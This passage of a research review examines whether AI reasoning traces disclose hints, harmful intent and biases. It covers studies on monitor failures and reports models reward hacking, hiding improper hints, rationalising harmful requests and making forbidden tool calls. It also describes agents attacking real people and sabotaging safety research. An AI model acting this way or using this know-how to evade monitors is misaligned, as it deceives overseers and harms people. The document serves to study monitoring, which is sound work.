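Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback teaches models to please an authority and to avoid disclosing that they used privileged information. A simpler possible explanation is that the models treated the restricted line as a stray part of the prompt that needed no reply, because it included a request for a research assistant to delete it before prompting the model. The professor's opinion, by contrast, was part of the conversation.

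How information reaches a model can greatly affect whether the model discloses it, even when the information is not improper. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences. For example, a model might learn that the user was conservative and then have to advise on a county vote about resettling Afghan refugees. The information appeared, in identical wording, either in the user's message or in a tool result. It was either a direct summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

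Among the answers that followed the preference, Gema and colleagues then counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. The rate was higher for all 15 models when the preference came in the user's message, by amounts ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 models also disclosed direct summaries more often than raw material.

A professor's opinion given in a sentence and an answer key placed in a metadata tag differ in format as well as source. The experiments by Young, Yu and Marioriyad all changed the wording or format along with the source, so none of them isolates the effect of impropriety. We can conclude only that models do not consistently hide improper hints, and that an explicit statement of wrongdoing can prompt them to mention such a hint.

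### Right and wrong answers

A hint's correctness is easier to study, because the same hint can be right for one question and wrong for another. Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles about the order of objects, such as which of five birds on a branch is furthest left. Their hints always pointed to option A, which was correct in 146 puzzles and wrong in the other 299. They used a strong hint, in which a developer's note stated that A was correct, and a weak one, in which the user suggested A and asked for the model's opinion.

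| Hint | Mentioned when right | Mentioned when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's note | 2 of 146 (1.4%) | 283 of 299 (94.6%) |
| User's opinion | 6 of 146 (4.1%) | 89 of 299 (29.8%) |

If we treat the right hints as the harmless cases and the wrong ones as the bad cases, the developer's note produces a gap of −93 percentage points. But this compares how often R1 mentioned each kind of hint, whether or not the hint influenced its answer. R1 solved all but one of the puzzles without hints, so it would almost certainly have reached the right answer anyway and may never have used the right hints.

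Most of the wrong hints failed as well. The developer's note led R1 to switch from a correct answer to A in only 31 puzzles, and R1 disclosed the note in 30 of them. The other 253 traces that mentioned a wrong note came from runs in which R1 did not adopt the note's answer. In those traces, R1 was commenting on a note it disagreed with, which is different from admitting that a note changed its answer.

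Conflict between the note and R1's own working can explain this pattern. R1 has no particular reason to mention the note if its working leads to the same answer, but if the two disagree, it has to deal with the contradiction before it can answer. In one puzzle, R1 worked out that the second bird from the right was the raven, option B. It then observed that the developer's note gave A and tried to reinterpret the question. It still considered B correct under the usual interpretation, but answered A and added a caveat.

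How often R1 checked its work fits the same explanation. It rechecked its reasoning or considered alternatives in about 62% of puzzles without a hint, 99.7% when the developer's note was wrong, and 45.2% when the note was right.

Cornish and Rogers take the fall in rechecking, to 45.2% of traces, as evidence that correct hints influenced R1 without its saying so. About 25 fewer traces included rechecking, and R1 mentioned the note in only two of the 146. Even if the note affected no other runs, R1 disclosed its influence in at most 8% of the affected ones. But R1's answer was the same either way, so it failed to disclose a reason to stop checking, not a reason for its answer.

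Cornish and Rogers also argue that if R1 ignored a correct hint, a faithful trace should have recorded that choice. This is a demanding standard, because a prompt contains many details the model doesn't use, and a monitor would gain little from a list of them.

### The replication on thirty models

A fairer comparison would include only cases in which the hint changed the answer, for both right and wrong hints. A replication of the Anthropic experiment, published in July 2026, comes closer to this. It covered thirty models, including ten Claude models and ten GPT models, and compared right and wrong hints on questions where the hint differed from the model's unaided answer. For right hints, these were questions the model had first got wrong.

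All thirty models disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. The researchers then examined two reasons the median might be too large.

The first concerns the judge, which required a trace both to mention the hint and to depend on it. When the hint is correct, a model can mention it and then find a valid solution, so the judge can't determine whether the hint or the solution produced the answer. When the researchers counted mentions alone, the median difference fell to 21 points.

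The other is luck, because a model that gets a question wrong once may get it right the next time without help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 15% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.1 in about 31%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a right hint changes a model's answer in 70 cases and the model discloses it in 49 of them, a rate of 70%. If the model also solves another 30 questions by itself and doesn't mention the hint, the measured rate falls to 49 of 100, or 49%. The researchers therefore ran every such question five times without a hint and dropped those that the model ever got right, which removed about 41% of them. After this change, the median difference fell from 34 points to 19.

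They made these two corrections separately. Applying both might leave a difference of only about six points if the corrections dealt with entirely different cases, but the difference would stay closer to 19 if they dealt largely with the same cases. There were also few usable questions for right hints, often a few dozen per model. The direction of the difference is therefore much better established than its size.

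The replication also complicates the explanation based on conflict, because right and wrong hints both disagreed with the model's unaided answer, yet the models mentioned the right ones less often. The difference may arise later, when the model tries to justify the hinted answer. If that answer is right, a valid argument for it exists, and a model that finds the argument no longer needs the hint. If it is wrong, the model has to cite the hint, make up a bad argument or leave the contradiction unresolved.

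In one case, DeepSeek-R1 was asked about an 87-year-old patient who refused insulin, and the prompt contained grading code that gave the answer as seeking a court-appointed guardian. R1's reasoning repeatedly favoured respecting the patient's refusal, returned to the code several times, and concluded that the refusal should be respected. Its final response nevertheless recommended a guardian on medical and legal grounds, without mentioning the code. Two judges disagreed about whether the reasoning disclosed the hint's influence, which left the case unresolved. The reasoning would have been useful to a monitor either way, because it mentioned the code and reached a conclusion that the final response contradicted.

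OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models are an exception to the general openness about wrong hints. They followed wrong hints more often than most models in the replication but rarely disclosed them, whereas GPT-5 had been fairly open. They disclosed right hints even less often. A model can therefore have a negative outcome gap and still leave most of its bad cases undisclosed, so we can't judge from the gap alone whether monitoring works. Part of the decline in disclosure since GPT-5 could be because OpenAI releases only summaries of these models' reasoning, so the researchers couldn't judge the full text.

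Recent Claude models still followed wrong hints, but less often than the models in the original study did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never adopted a user's wrong opinion, but the leaked grading code changed its answers far more than any other wrong hint did. This makes it harder to compare disclosure across hint sources in newer models, because a harmless hint that rarely changes answers leaves almost no cases in which to measure disclosure.

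### Improper hints that give the right answer

A coding agent that weakens a test to get a pass has cheated successfully. The nearest equivalent in a hint experiment is a stolen answer key that gives the right answer. Young's hints and those of Yu and colleagues all pointed to wrong answers, so their improper hints represent cheating that fails. If conflict encourages disclosure, models in those experiments may have been open about stolen keys partly because the keys were wrong.

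Marioriyad and colleagues varied the source and correctness of the answer together. The figures below are the shares of usable responses, pooled over their four datasets, that mentioned a hint given as a plain answer.

| Model and source of the hint | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, professor | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, restricted data | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o, professor | 5.3% | 10.8% |
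| GPT-4o, restricted data | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Gemini mentioned the hint least often when it was both improper and right. GPT-4o mentioned the restricted data in five responses out of almost 400 whether it was right or wrong. For both models, testing a monitor on a professor's wrong opinion would have greatly overstated its ability to catch successful use of restricted data.

The rates in the table are less reliable than they look. Gemini often broke the required format, and on competition problems with the professor's wrong answer, only 35 of its 100 responses were usable. Both models are also old. They mentioned hints more often when the researchers gave an expression to calculate instead of a plain answer. The restricted line's odd wording, including its request for deletion, may have lowered the rates for both right and wrong answers.

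R1's behaviour with the developer's note points the same way. Cornish and Rogers chose the note partly to see whether R1 would treat it as illicit and try to conceal it. R1 called the note hidden in nine cases, but it openly mentioned almost all the wrong notes, so it was not concealing them as a rule. It mentioned only two of the right ones. An overseer checking whether R1 had seen an improper note would have found out mostly when the note was wrong and so of no use to R1.

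### How far a wrong quiz answer can stand for a harmful act

A wrong quiz answer and a harmful act are both outcomes that overseers don't want, and in both cases a monitor may be able to find the reason in the trace. A conflict between a rule and a goal could also make a model write about a harmful act. If a prompt prohibits editing the tests and the agent can't fix the bug, it may deliberate in writing about whether to break the rule or give up on the goal. The hint that let the model decide whether to use unauthorised information may have had this effect.

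For this reason, the experiments with wrong hints are most informative about actions that contradict something the model is attending to, such as an explicit instruction or its own conclusion. They are less informative about harmful acts that fit the task without such a contradiction. For example, an agent can make a test pass simply by changing the test's expected value. Nothing in its reasoning contradicts the edit, so unless it considers whether the edit is allowed, it has no more to explain than a model whose hint agrees with its answer.

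Wrong answers also leave signs in the reasoning that harmful acts need not leave. Zaman and Srivastava give examples of reasoning that never mentions the hint but is distorted by it, sometimes with false statements. In one, the model interpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to be kept clear. Yu and colleagues found a similar case in a question about coin flips. A retrained version of Gemma wrote the correct expression, 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, but gave its value as the hinted answer, 0.24609375, instead of 0.234375.

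A monitor with a calculator could catch that error without knowing about the hint, so disclosure rates may understate how well a monitor can detect wrong answers. But a harmful act doesn't have to involve an error. A command that deletes a backup is equally valid whether or not the agent has permission, and each step leading to it may be correct. A monitor that relies on finding mistakes in the reasoning would do worse on competent misconduct than on wrong quiz answers.

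The judges in hint experiments have another advantage, which is that they are told what to look for. Young's judges received the type of hint and the answer it pointed to before checking the trace for an acknowledgement. A monitor in ordinary use isn't told which file, message or instruction may have influenced the agent. It might miss the importance of a passing reference to a grading script, which a judge already told about the script would count as disclosure.

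Finally, a model has little reason to conceal that a professor misled it. It may have much more reason to conceal cheating if its training punished cheating that graders could see. Tests that use wrong hints from innocent sources therefore don't measure this kind of concealment.

A right answer from a prohibited source is a better stand-in for successful cheating. The previous section's matched experiment, with a permitted and a prohibited document, would test this if both documents gave the right answer to a question the model almost never solves by itself. A second pair of hints with a wrong answer would show how much of the model's disclosure depends on the conflict between the hint and its own reasoning.

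## Does the written reasoning predict harmful answers and actions?

Unlike the judge in a hint experiment, a monitor looking for harmful behaviour has to work out from the reasoning what the model is about to do or has just done. Written reasoning often helps, and in one matched experiment it exposed harmful instructions more than harmless ones. But models sometimes name a danger and go ahead anyway, or explain it away with a bad argument, so a reader who takes such reasoning at face value will expect the wrong outcome.

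### Predicting whether a model will refuse

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) directly tested whether written reasoning predicts harmful answers. They sent harmful requests to five open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The requests came from StrongReject, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether models refuse. They cut each reasoning trace off after its first sentence, its second sentence and so on, and had the model answer from each point. For one model on StrongReject, 313 requests produced 10,263 pairs of reasoning and answer. An automated judge then labelled each answer as safe (a refusal) or unsafe.

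The monitors had to predict the label from the request and the reasoning. Seven computer science graduate students, several OpenAI models and some smaller text classifiers worked from the text. Their predictions were compared with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reasons) instead of the words. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for a model called s1.1-7B.

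| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing in the right proportions | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| Best text method | 52.1 | 52.0 | 65.0 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The text misled readers because it often contained signs of both a safe and a harmful answer. In one StrongReject case, the model wrote that the task was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave harmful instructions. The students reported that neither the length of a trace nor words such as "illegal" reliably indicated what the model would do. Students given 100 labelled examples to study did slightly worse than those given none. The traces were in coherent English, so poor readability was not the cause of the students' errors.

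The probe's advantage is less clear when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how well a monitor ranks answers from most to least likely to be safe, without fixing a cut-off. On the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the best text classifier beat the probe, 53.2 to 52.7 on one and 61.1 to 54.2 on the other. The probe's higher F1 on those models may therefore come partly from a better cut-off. The probe learned its cut-off from labelled traces, whereas the text classifiers that ranked answers best were built to judge finished answers.

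The design also made the text look less informative than complete traces would have been, because most traces stopped partway and some may not have contained a decision yet. A model can also decide whether to refuse without writing anything. The probe reached an F1 of about 50 before the model had written any reasoning, and 75 to 80 by the end, which suggests that the model had often partly settled on its response before it began to reason.

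### Which outcomes the readers got wrong

These scores don't show whether monitors mispredict unsafe answers more often than safe ones. Chan and colleagues treated "safe" as the positive class, so F1 measures how well a monitor picks out safe answers. The formula doesn't count unsafe answers that the monitor predicted correctly.

Very different monitors can therefore have the same F1. The score for random guessing implies that about 27% of the StrongReject answers were safe. Out of 100 answers, a monitor that identified all 27 safe ones but caught only 23 of the 73 unsafe ones (a recall of 32%) would have an F1 of about 52. A monitor that caught all 73 unsafe answers but identified only 9 or 10 of the safe ones would have about the same F1.

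Chan and colleagues also report accuracy for the students, which allows a rough estimate of the counts. Students without labelled examples averaged 78% accuracy and an F1 of 0.57 on 60 cases. If 27% of those cases were safe, the following counts come close to both figures.

| Actual answer | Predicted safe | Predicted unsafe | Share predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (16) | 9 | 7 | 56% |
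| Unsafe (44) | 6 | 38 | 86% |

On this estimate, the students mispredicted safe answers more often than unsafe ones, the opposite of what a positive outcome gap would produce. The order would reverse only if 11 or fewer of the 60 answers were safe. However, the students may have done better on unsafe answers because they expected most answers to be unsafe. Someone who guessed "unsafe" every time would have been right about all 44 unsafe answers and 73% accurate overall, only a little worse than the students' 78%. As monitors, the students would have raised a false alarm on 7 of the 16 refusals.

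Monitors can also miss cheating, and these misses, rather than false alarms, were their biggest failures in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). However, the researchers had trained the monitored models on faulty rewards, which can lead a model to justify its bad behaviour in its reasoning.

### Models that recognise a harm and proceed

Chan and colleagues tested models whose developers had started with safety-trained models and trained them further on mathematics and science, without repeating the safety training. A later paper, *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied several models of this kind, including some of the same ones. Its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior*, suggests why their reasoning pointed toward both safe and harmful answers.

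The models recognised that a request was harmful, then invented an innocent reason for it. A model asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop might suppose, with no evidence in the prompt, that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences. It then treated the request as less harmful and complied. A reader who looks only for an acknowledgement of harm would expect a refusal, but could notice the invented excuse by comparing the reasoning with the prompt. A small amount of training on safety reasoning was enough to prevent the behaviour, so the poor predictions on these models may not carry over to models with such training.

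Larger models working as agents also recognise risks and proceed anyway. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on simulated work in six regulated fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance. Each model had mock tools for looking up and exporting data, and most scenarios included an attempt to get it to use them on off-limits data. Fixed rules, rather than a language model's judgement, determined whether it had attempted a forbidden tool call.

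One of Cartagena and Teixeira's measures, risk-acknowledged departure, counts runs in which the reasoning explicitly mentions a risk and the model makes a forbidden call anyway. They treat it as exploratory. Reasoning was available only for DeepSeek and Claude, and the measure matches only ten patterns of wording, so it misses some cases.

When a model names a risk and then makes a forbidden call anyway, someone who expects it to stop after noticing the risk will predict its action wrongly, but a monitor that flags every mention of risk will catch it. That monitor will also raise a false alarm each time a model names a risk and then holds back. Risk-acknowledged departure leaves out those false alarms because it counts only runs with a forbidden call, so it can't show by itself how well mentions of risk predict bad actions.

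The main finding of *Mind the GAP* is that all six models sometimes refused in their final replies after attempting the forbidden tool call. In one pharmaceutical case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, although it had called the tools to query and export restricted data. Models refused after attempting a forbidden call in 219 runs even when the prompt told them to check that each action was authorised.

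Some of these refusals may have been sincere. The reply comes after the tool calls, so a model that looked up the data, realised it was sensitive and declined to pass it on would count as contradicting itself. A monitor that read only the reply would still miss that the model had tried to access the data.

Cartagena and Teixeira also cite ODCV-Bench, a test of agents under pressure to meet performance targets, in which models recognised their own actions as unethical in up to 93.5% of cases. That figure comes from a separate evaluation step. It indicates that the models could recognise the problem, but this helps a monitor only if they write about it while acting.

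### Reasoning that matches the outcome

Reasoning and outcome agree much more closely when a model gives in to a user who insists on a wrong answer. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (August 2026), Islam, Okuyama and colleagues studied this in five models that reason about images. The questions involved reading clocks, interpreting pathology slides, solving mathematics problems with figures, and judging people in photographs without relying on stereotypes. The researchers kept only questions that a model had first answered correctly, then had a user assert a wrong answer in one of five ways, from a bare statement to a claim of authority.

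A panel of language models judged whether each model gave in to the user in its reasoning and, separately, in its final answer. The two rates were almost the same. When the pressure came in a single message, Mistral Small 4 gave in most often, in 61.4% of its reasoning traces and 59.6% of its answers. Gemini 3 Flash gave in least often, in 17.9% and 17.0%.

Similar totals don't prove that the same runs account for both. The totals would also match if the model gave in while reasoning but answered correctly in some runs, and stayed firm while reasoning but answered wrongly in about as many others. The judges also saw the answer while assessing the reasoning, unlike the students in the refusal experiment, which may have made the two labels agree more.

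An intervention by Islam and colleagues provides better evidence. They took cases in which a model had given in to pressure from the user, replaced its reasoning with what it had written before that pressure, and let it answer again. On the mathematics problems, 79.2% of the answers became correct. The model's answer depended on its written reasoning, so someone reading that reasoning had a good chance of predicting the answer.

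The type of task may explain much of the contrast with refusals. A model has to work out the answer to a geometry problem, but it can decide whether to comply with a request before it writes anything. The type of bad outcome also matters, because a wrong answer may show up as an error in the working, as it sometimes did in the hint experiments.

### Harmful and harmless instructions compared

None of these studies compares harmful behaviour with otherwise similar harmless behaviour. Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026) come close in *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*. They wrote 100 pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message. Both prompts in a pair gave the model the same expert role and told it not to refer to its instructions. One also told it to do something harmless, such as use metric units, and the other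 told it to do something harmful, such as promote a fictional investment product or put a subtle security flaw into code. The user's question was the same for both.

A search of the reasoning traces found that five of the eight models referred explicitly to their instructions more often when the directive was harmful. The difference averaged 8.2 percentage points across the five and was 13.9 points for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. Of the other three models, two mentioned their instructions in nearly every trace and one hardly ever did, whether or not the directive was harmful.

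Shi and colleagues then gave the reasoning to a monitor, a language model that had not seen the instructions. For all eight models, the monitor was better at telling a harmful directive from no directive than at telling a harmless directive from no directive. Among traces where the keyword search found nothing, it flagged 94.7% of those with harmful directives and 64.7% of those with harmless ones. The 64.7% probably includes many false alarms, because for four of the models the monitor did no better than chance at telling a harmless directive from none.

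On a matched set of harmful cases, the monitor also identified the specific aim of the directive more often from the reasoning (80.6% of the time) than from the final answer alone (58.2%).

These results amount to a negative outcome gap, but harm itself does not seem to cause it. A harmful directive usually conflicts with the expert's role. For example, a financial adviser who promotes a fake product has to argue against sound financial advice. Shi and colleagues therefore added harmful directives that fitted the role and harmless ones that conflicted with it. When they analysed both factors together, conflict with the role predicted exposure, but harm did not. Similarly, in the hint experiments, models wrote more about a hint that contradicted their own working.

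The experiment's design also limits how far the result extends to other harmful acts. The rates cover every run, whether or not the model carried out the directive, and the researchers supplied the harmful aim in writing. When a model takes a harmful shortcut for convenience, there is no such instruction that could appear in its reasoning.

### When the actions look innocent

Reading a model's reasoning matters most when its actions alone don't show that anything is wrong. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026), a September report in Science News, covers research on how monitoring can fail in this situation. The research appears to be *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026).

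Shiromani and Richter used recorded runs in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on command-line coding tasks. In 1,095 runs, the model had passed the automatic check without doing the intended work, which researchers call reward hacking. In another 984, it had solved the task honestly. After removing runs in which the model named the trick in a command, they compared a monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions with one that read only the actions.

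In 251 runs, or 23% of the hacks, the first monitor caught the hack and the second, which read only actions, missed it. Shiromani and Richter call these hacks reasoning-dependent. They class the other 77% as visible in the actions, as when an agent writes the expected result straight into the output file. The 23% depends partly on the monitoring setup, since the share ranged from 9.7% to 43.7% when they changed the action-only monitor or the false positive rate they allowed.

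The proportion also depended on the kind of hack. About 34% of hacks that left out or faked part of the work were reasoning-dependent, compared with 9% of those that tampered with a program or a measurement. Tampering usually requires a suspicious command, while leaving something out may look like ordinary work unless the agent writes that it is skipping a requirement.

Shiromani and Richter tested how much the monitor relied on the reasoning by giving it versions of the same runs with identical actions but reasoning that no longer revealed bad intent.

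| Hacks | Caught with the original reasoning | Caught without the signs of intent |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of hacks the first monitor had caught | 98% | 73% |
| Reasoning-dependent hacks | 96% | 4% |

The overall figure falls by much less because most hacks remain visible in the actions. If models stopped writing about their intentions, the monitor would miss nearly all the hacks that reading the reasoning had helped it catch, but a developer who reported only the overall figure could conclude that it would still work reasonably well. Monitoring may depend on the reasoning even more in other tasks. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor caught 95% of reward hacks when it read the reasoning and 60% from the actions alone.

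Live agents left more evidence for a monitor to find. Shiromani and Richter told agents based on Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek to hack 27 tasks. A monitor with its threshold set from each model's honest solutions caught all 127 resulting hacks, although 13 only narrowly. The actions alone revealed 111 of the hacks, so only the other 16 tested whether the written reasoning would reveal one. Catching all 16 is still consistent with a long-run miss rate of about one in six for such hacks.

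This study can't measure how often models reveal their intent, because a hack counted as reasoning-dependent only if a monitor that read the whole trace had caught it. The group therefore excludes any hack that neither the actions nor the reasoning revealed, and those are the hacks that would make an outcome gap dangerous.

### What the reasoning showed in real incidents

In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing attacked real people and organisations. Their task was a capture-the-flag challenge, which involves retrieving protected data from a simulated network, but they also had access to the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts them in 9 of 43 runs of the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, according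 to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined the model's reasoning in the incident and in simulated replications of it. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated and part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in models from other developers.

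Mythos 5 could therefore discuss its targets openly and still give a misleading account of the attack. A monitor that flags any attack on an outside person would have had plenty of evidence. A monitor that judges the agent's intent might have treated the target as simulated, especially since targets in tests often are. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder for this reason.

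We can't tell from the reasoning whether Mythos 5 was mistaken or was making an excuse. Its answers to direct questions show that it could recognise the harm, but it may not have drawn on that knowledge while pursuing the flag. Either way, the monitor has to use evidence from outside the reasoning, such as the network address the agent is contacting, to check the claim that a person is simulated.

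Anthropic found a similar pattern when it investigated other incidents from cybersecurity tests of its models. It reports that Claude showed "biased reasoning", tending to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was reckless in narrowly pursuing a task. The incident that most concerned Anthropic also involved Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software.

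The mismatch between reasoning and action can be more direct. *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, a news summary of another AISI test, reports that an earlier model called Mythos Preview sabotaged the research in 7% of one set of cases. In most of those, its output did not match its reasoning. This doesn't measure the outcome gap without the rate of such mismatches in runs where the model did not sabotage anything. But a monitor that relied on the stated plan would have got most of the sabotage cases wrong.

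Rein (2026) is more optimistic about current models in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a post for the evaluation organisation METR. Rein observes that recent incidents left significant evidence in reasoning traces and logs, and that models still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. In one case at OpenAI, the monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the run three minutes later.

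However, known incidents are a biased sample, because people are more likely to discover the ones that leave evidence. In AISI's incident, the reasoning contained useful evidence, but AISI's security team discovered the attacks by noticing unusual data transfers leaving the research systems.

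## Which undesirable influences go unmentioned?

Some influences on a model's decisions arise without a planted hint. A model may favour a job applicant because of the name on the résumé, or behave well because it recognises a safety test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. Researchers have documented many such cases, but few have checked whether models mention harmless influences of the same kind more often.

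Turpin and colleagues found early examples in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 short stories about two people from different social groups and asked which of them had, for example, tried to buy drugs. Each story included a weak clue about each person, and a second version swapped the clues. The models sometimes gave the stereotyped answer to both versions, although a model relying on the clues would have changed its answer. They justified the answer with whichever clue fit and did not mention the stereotype.

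The same paper also tested a harmless influence. When the correct option in every worked example was A, the models became more likely to answer A to a new question. Their reasoning did not mention that pattern either.

### Opposite questions, same answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for similar inconsistencies in models' answers to factual questions. They asked pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", excluding pairs where the same answer could be right for both. If a model regularly answers no to both, something other than the facts must be affecting its answers.

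Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, it correctly said no in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200. It compared hemispheres to answer the first question in one trace, but in another it answered the second by arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

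The full test covered 4,834 pairs and 15 models, with ten answers to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or towards no on similar questions.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13%. Reasoning models had much lower rates, with 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. Some of the flagged pairs were probably flukes. When the researchers collected more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still counted as unfaithful.

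These figures are not disclosure rates, because they also depend on how strongly a model leans towards yes or no. A model with no lean would score zero even if it never disclosed its influences. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that word order may change which facts a model recalls, in which case the reasoning could accurately report what the model recalled, even if the recall was faulty. They consider rationalisation more likely, partly because they could detect some of the lean in the models' activations before the reasoning began.

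A bias towards answering "no" leads to wrong answers, but a model would have no obvious reason to hide it, so it is closer to the pattern of A's than to the stereotype.

### Race and gender in hiring

Hiring experiments test an influence that employers are legally forbidden to act on. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés, changing only details that signal race or gender, such as the name. In simple prompts, an instruction not to discriminate almost eliminated bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

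Karvonen and Marks used keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o to check the reasoning of three models that showed a bias, and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason, on the 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal had reversed its decision. None of that reasoning acknowledged race or gender either. Even if the true disclosure rate were as high as about 5%, a sample of 63 could still contain no disclosures by chance.

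Some of the 63 decisions may have changed for reasons other than a general preference for one group. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) shows how often this can happen. The study gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two applicants differently in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White-sounding name in 953 and the Black-sounding name in 443, so almost a third of these differences went against its overall bias. The newer models showed either no clear racial gap or one of up to 3 percentage points in favour of Black-sounding names. The models had to answer with a single word, so the experiment measures bias but not whether they disclose it.

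Models can still infer a candidate's ethnicity and gender when names are removed from résumés. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on anonymised Singaporean résumés. The languages candidates listed were enough for models to infer ethnicity, and hobbies helped them infer gender. A model could therefore praise a candidate's hobby in its trace without disclosing that it had used the hobby to infer gender.

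Written reasoning does not reliably reduce the bias either. Tan and colleagues found that asking for explanations may amplify it. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, asking for reasoning removed a measurable racial bias in one setting, but the bias returned when the employer became more selective.

The instructions not to discriminate did not encourage disclosure, whereas explicit mentions of wrongdoing seemed to in the hint experiments. This may be because a name can influence how a model judges a résumé without the model ever facing a choice it could discuss.

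### Searching for influences that nobody suspected

The hiring studies can find only the biases that researchers think to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. One language model reads a sample of applications and proposes factors that might affect a decision. For each factor, a model writes two versions of each application, one that strengthens the factor and one that weakens or removes it. If the decisions differ in one direction more often than chance would explain, the factor has an influence. It counts as unmentioned if the tested model's reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

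To test the method, the researchers put biases in Gemma 3 27B's instructions. The method found 85% of the biases that the model was told to keep secret, and never reported one that the model stated openly.

They then ran the search on seven models that made hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. The unmentioned influences changed acceptance rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race or ethnicity effects favoured minority groups. In one case, adding a sentence about an applicant's minority religion led Claude Sonnet 4 to approve a loan it would otherwise have rejected. The finances were identical, but Claude described the applicant's debt as an insurmountable concern when it rejected the loan and as outweighed by creditworthiness when it approved it. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

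The search also found influences that are less clearly improper. Both Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, usually without mentioning it. The table compares the effects of unmentioned factors on the Gemma models and Claude in the same task, in percentage points.

| Factor in loan decisions | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal tone | Unmentioned (3.3) | Unmentioned (4.4) | No effect found |
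| English proficiency | Unmentioned (3.5) | Unmentioned (4.8) | No effect found |
| Minority ethnicity | Mentioned | Mentioned | Unmentioned (6.0) |
| Religion | Mentioned | Mentioned | Unmentioned (3.7) |

Gemma mentioned ethnicity and religion more readily than tone, the opposite of what we would expect if models were generally less open about improper influences. English proficiency is harder to classify because it could be a proxy for national origin.

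However, the table doesn't give an outcome gap for Gemma. To save money, the search drops factors that a model often cites, without testing whether they affect its decisions. So Gemma may have discussed ethnicity often without being much influenced by it. The search also counts a factor as mentioned when the model only dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast, the most open of the seven models about demographics, described them in loan decisions as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If demographics did influence those decisions, that statement would mislead readers who believed it, though it would alert suspicious readers to the possibility.

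### Recognising a test

Developers also worry about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every safety evaluation and still be dangerous in use. Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often it appears in the model's written reasoning.

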